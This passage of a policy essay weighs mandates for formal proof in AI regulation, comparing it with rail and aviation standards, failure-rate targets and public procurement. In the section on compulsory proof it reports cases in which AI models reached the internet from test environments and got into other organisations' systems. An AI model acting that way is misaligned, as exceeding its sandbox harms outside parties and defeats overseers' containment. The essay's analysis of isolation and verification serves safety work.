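*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on risk management, gives proof a clearer role than any of these. A regulator would set an acceptable level for each kind of risk, and developers would have to show that the risk from their work stayed below it. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons or for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper compares this requirement with American nuclear regulation, under which a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

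Developers could support their case with evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and how they built it. Formal arguments, such as a proof that the hardware meets its security requirements or that the code is safe to run, would count as evidence. According to the paper, there are few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems so far; if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with mathematical guarantees, it might cost more than ordinary methods, and governments might have to require it above a certain level of capability.

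The example limits don't specify a time period. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model and companies released a hundred such models a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000 per year. Nobody can measure a risk as small as 1 in 100,000 by testing a model, because the catastrophe depends on what people do with the model.

### The case for a mandate

Suppose two companies each spend £1 million developing a controller for power stations, and one of them spends another £200,000 on a proof. If the buyer can't tell what the proof is worth, or if other people would bear most of the cost of a blackout, the cheaper product wins. If a mandate requires both products to have a proof, the unverified one loses its price advantage. The companies then compete partly on how cheaply they can produce proofs, so they have a reason to buy better tools and design software that is easier to verify.

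A mandate would also assure toolmakers of customers. RATP could justify paying for B's tools because it was about to require B for Line 14. If a rule covered a whole industry, many suppliers could share the cost of a tool from the start.

The best evidence for a mandate is that few new companies appear to have adopted proof because EN 50128 "highly recommends" it or because DO-333 permits it. If AI developers respond to incentives in the same way, few will produce proofs under a standard that only recommends or permits them.

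Testing is also a weaker alternative for AI than it was for train control. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time when only minor formatting details changed. A model that passes a safety test might fail the same test with slightly different punctuation.

### The case against

There is no agreed specification for a safe general model. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan depends on measuring "loss of control" and AI self-improvement, and that no accepted measures of either exist. The plan also doesn't define "severe risk". If a law required proof without specifying what must be proved, developers would choose properties that were easy to prove, such as that a chatbot's replies never exceed a certain length.

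A detailed law could be just as unhelpful. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary safety rules. He thinks that with a rigid list of requirements, those that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. Legislation is also much harder to change than a company's own rules. Britain's defence ministry kept Defence Standard 00-55 for 14 years, even though its suppliers objected from the start.

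Customers may also be able to avoid the mandate by downloading an AI model whose developer has published its weights, or by using a service based abroad. Passengers on Line 14 can't choose a train with unapproved software. The more a mandate adds to the price of approved models, the more attractive the alternatives become. An authority has more control over businesses that need its permission to operate, since it can forbid a railway or grid operator to use an unapproved system wherever the supplier is based.

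A mandate could benefit large companies because proof has a high fixed cost. If verifying a model costs $10 million, a company with 100 million customers pays 10 cents per customer, while one with 100,000 customers pays $100. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as Anthropic's plan does. According to Quartz (2026), the plan would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. But an exemption restores the price advantage of small, unverified rivals, which a proof mandate is meant to remove. The mandate would also then cover mainly large general models, which are the hardest to specify.

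### "A DMV for AI"

In August 2026 Sacks dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle departments that many Americans associate with queues. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. He also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules only it could easily comply with.

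Amodei answered that the effect of regulation "really depends" on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while favouring smaller ones. Kahn, an editor at *Fortune*, added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. He pointed out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. He also said Washington could exempt models built for national security, though he thought such an exemption would be unwise.

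Amodei's exemptions and Kahn's restaurant example are reasonable answers on competition, although China's labelling rules are a poor guide to whether China would delay a powerful model for safety reasons. Neither answer deals with the queue for testing, which would depend on the number of testers. Amodei's authorised private firms could shorten it, but a firm that depends on developers for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier companies, a government assessor might be faster as well as more independent.

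With a formal proof, the developer does most of the work before applying, and a small program can then check the finished proof quickly. But officials would still have to decide whether the specification was the right one, and applications might wait for that decision instead.

### Rules take years and models change in months

Binding technical rules have been slow to write, even for industries that change much less quickly than AI.

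| Rule | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178B to DO-178C | 1992 to December 2011 | 19 years |
| A new edition of a railway standard | Typical interval | About 10 years |
| ED-324, for machine learning in aviation | 2019 to December 2026, still a draft | 7 years so far |
| Definition of a reportable incident under a 2022 US cyber law | 2022 to June 2026, still unsettled | 4 years so far |
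| First deadlines under the White House accord | 29 September to 31 December 2026 | 3 months |

DO-178C took nearly seven years to write, rather than the full 19, since the committee first met in 2005. That is still a long time in AI. Amodei says that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years before his essay, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

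The accord was fast because it is voluntary and leaves the standards to the companies. American agencies writing binding rules have to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons for each change. Khan argues that this process protects against regulatory capture and lets companies plan, so an authority that skipped it would lose those benefits. She also warns against cancelling state laws before a federal replacement works, because that could leave developers with no working rules for years.

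The rapid pace of AI development is a weaker objection to rules about what surrounds a model than to rules about the model itself. If a supplier replaces the AI that controls a power grid, the limit on how much current a line may carry stays the same. A proof that a gatekeeper enforces that limit also remains valid, as long as the grid has not changed.

Proof can even become cheaper than testing if a supplier changes models often. Suppose that testing an AI controller takes 10 person-months for every new model. Proving a gatekeeper takes 30 person-months once, and connecting each model to it takes one person-month. By the cost model used for aviation and rail, the two cost the same at 30/(10 − 1), or about 3.3 models, so the gatekeeper is cheaper from the fourth. A supplier that changes models every three months would reach its fourth model in nine months, while one that changes every two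 years would need six years. This assumes that the authority accepts the gatekeeper in place of testing each model for safety.

### Four ways to write the mandate

A government could require proof, set a maximum failure rate and let suppliers meet it by proof or other means, limit what unverified AI may do, or require proof only in its own contracts. The table compares these four options on the five conditions that favoured proof in transport.

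| Condition | Compulsory proof | Failure-rate target | Cap on unverified AI | Public procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers cannot avoid it | Yes, if enforced on imports | They can avoid proof by testing | Yes, where users need a licence | Only when selling to that buyer |
| Agreed specification | For narrow functions only | If people agree what counts as a failure | Often, from existing safety rules | Buyer and seller can negotiate it |
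| Feasible on schedule | Not for general models | Suppliers can test instead | Suppliers can sell for lesser uses meanwhile | Buyer can pay for tools first |
| Proof replaces tests | Only if the rule allows it | If the authority gives credit | If the authority gives credit | If the buyer and any regulator agree |
| Somebody can judge it | Needs a skilled authority | Needs skill in statistics and proof | Sector regulators have a start | Depends on the buyer |

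### Compulsory proof for small parts

Requiring proof makes sense for parts that are small, common and easy to specify. One example is a payment check that prevents an AI from spending more than its user allows. Another is the software that isolates an AI system from the rest of a computer. AWS has shown that this kind of isolation can be proved for its own servers.

Isolation is a problem for AI developers. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. A law could require proved isolation for such tests. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet. A proof about the isolation software would not have helped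 unless somebody also checked the settings, as RATP did with Line 14's data.

Requiring proofs for a whole general model would either effectively ban such models or lead developers to prove only trivial properties. A government might want a ban, but it would be more honest to enact one openly.

### A failure-rate target

Levy and Perl propose that a regulator publish an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then determine whether a system meets the target. The tester takes sample inputs, disturbs each one slightly many times and records how confident the system is in its strongest wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The method does not need access to the system's weights, so a regulator could repeat it after every update.

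Levy and Perl's example is a car's emergency braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation. The evidence for their method does not cover rates that low. On small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, but a rate of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations out on a bell curve, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. Levy and Perl would also use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. For a margin *m* and a 1% chance of error, it requires ln(100)/(2*m*²) samples. If *m* is one in a billion, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, or some 73,000 years of testing at a million samples a second.

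The test also begins with pictures the system has classified correctly, so a pedestrian the system misses in the original picture would not count against it. The test excludes deliberate attacks too. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and did not certify a real one.

A supplier could use a proof instead of tests to show that its system meets a public target for failure rate. Its choice would depend on how strict the target is. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *f* takes about 3/*f* tests without a failure. If each test costs one cent, a target of 1 in 100,000 costs $3,000 to demonstrate and a target of one in a billion costs $30 million. A proof costing $5 million would be cheaper only for targets stricter than about 6 in a billion. If each test is a long task that costs $10 to run, the same proof would be cheaper for targets stricter than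 about 6 in a million.

A lenient target would therefore create demand for statistical analysis rather than proof. A strict target could increase demand for proof in markets where engineers can define a failure exactly, such as collision avoidance, braking control or the dose limit on a medical pump. Regulators would also have to decide how to count a proof toward the target, because a proof does not yield a failure rate.

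### A cap that proof can lift

EASA's proposals and the draft aviation standard already cap machine learning at about DAL C, but verifying a network doesn't raise that cap. A cap would create more demand for proof if a proof could lift it. For example, a grid regulator could let any AI advise human operators but allow it to move switches only through a proved gatekeeper.

Such a rule gives the supplier of a verified system a market that its rivals cannot enter, though they can still sell for less dangerous uses. Authorities can also enforce it through businesses they already supervise, so those businesses cannot avoid it by using a foreign or free model. The rule best suits rail, aviation, electricity and DNA synthesis, because each has functions with fairly clear limits. Governments would first have to license the owners of DNA synthesis machines.

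Suppliers would have a reason to call their systems "advisory" to stay below the cap. *Bounding the Black Box* cites evidence that people who oversee fast automated decisions tend to trust them too readily. An operator who approves every suggestion in two seconds offers little protection, so the regulator would have to look at both the system's label and how people use it.

Lawmakers can also set limits by type of user. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would require independent testing, before deployment, of chatbots that children are likely to use. Proof could do little for these chatbots overall, since nobody can formally specify a conversation that is safe for a child. It could help with limited rules, such as preventing a child's account from making purchases.

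### Proof in public contracts

A public buyer can act without new legislation and specify one system at a time, as RATP did. It can also pay for tools before it demands their use. Britain's ARIA is already paying for security software with machine-checked proofs, though as a research funder it does not promise to buy the results. The American executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. Agencies running a programme of that kind could favour formally verified products where they exist, so small buyers would not each need their own experts to judge them.

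The buyer controls only its own purchases, so it probably could not dictate how a company trains an assistant sold to millions of other customers. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan includes a procurement condition for frontier models and relies on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. European buyers must also allow equivalent methods, and RATP's experience suggests that suppliers will use them.

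Procurement therefore fits metros, air traffic control, defence equipment and public computer security, where the state buys systems built to its requirements. A public buyer of a general assistant could still demand proofs about which payments the assistant can make, which files it can open and which computers it can reach. None of the four designs would produce a proof that the assistant's advice is good.
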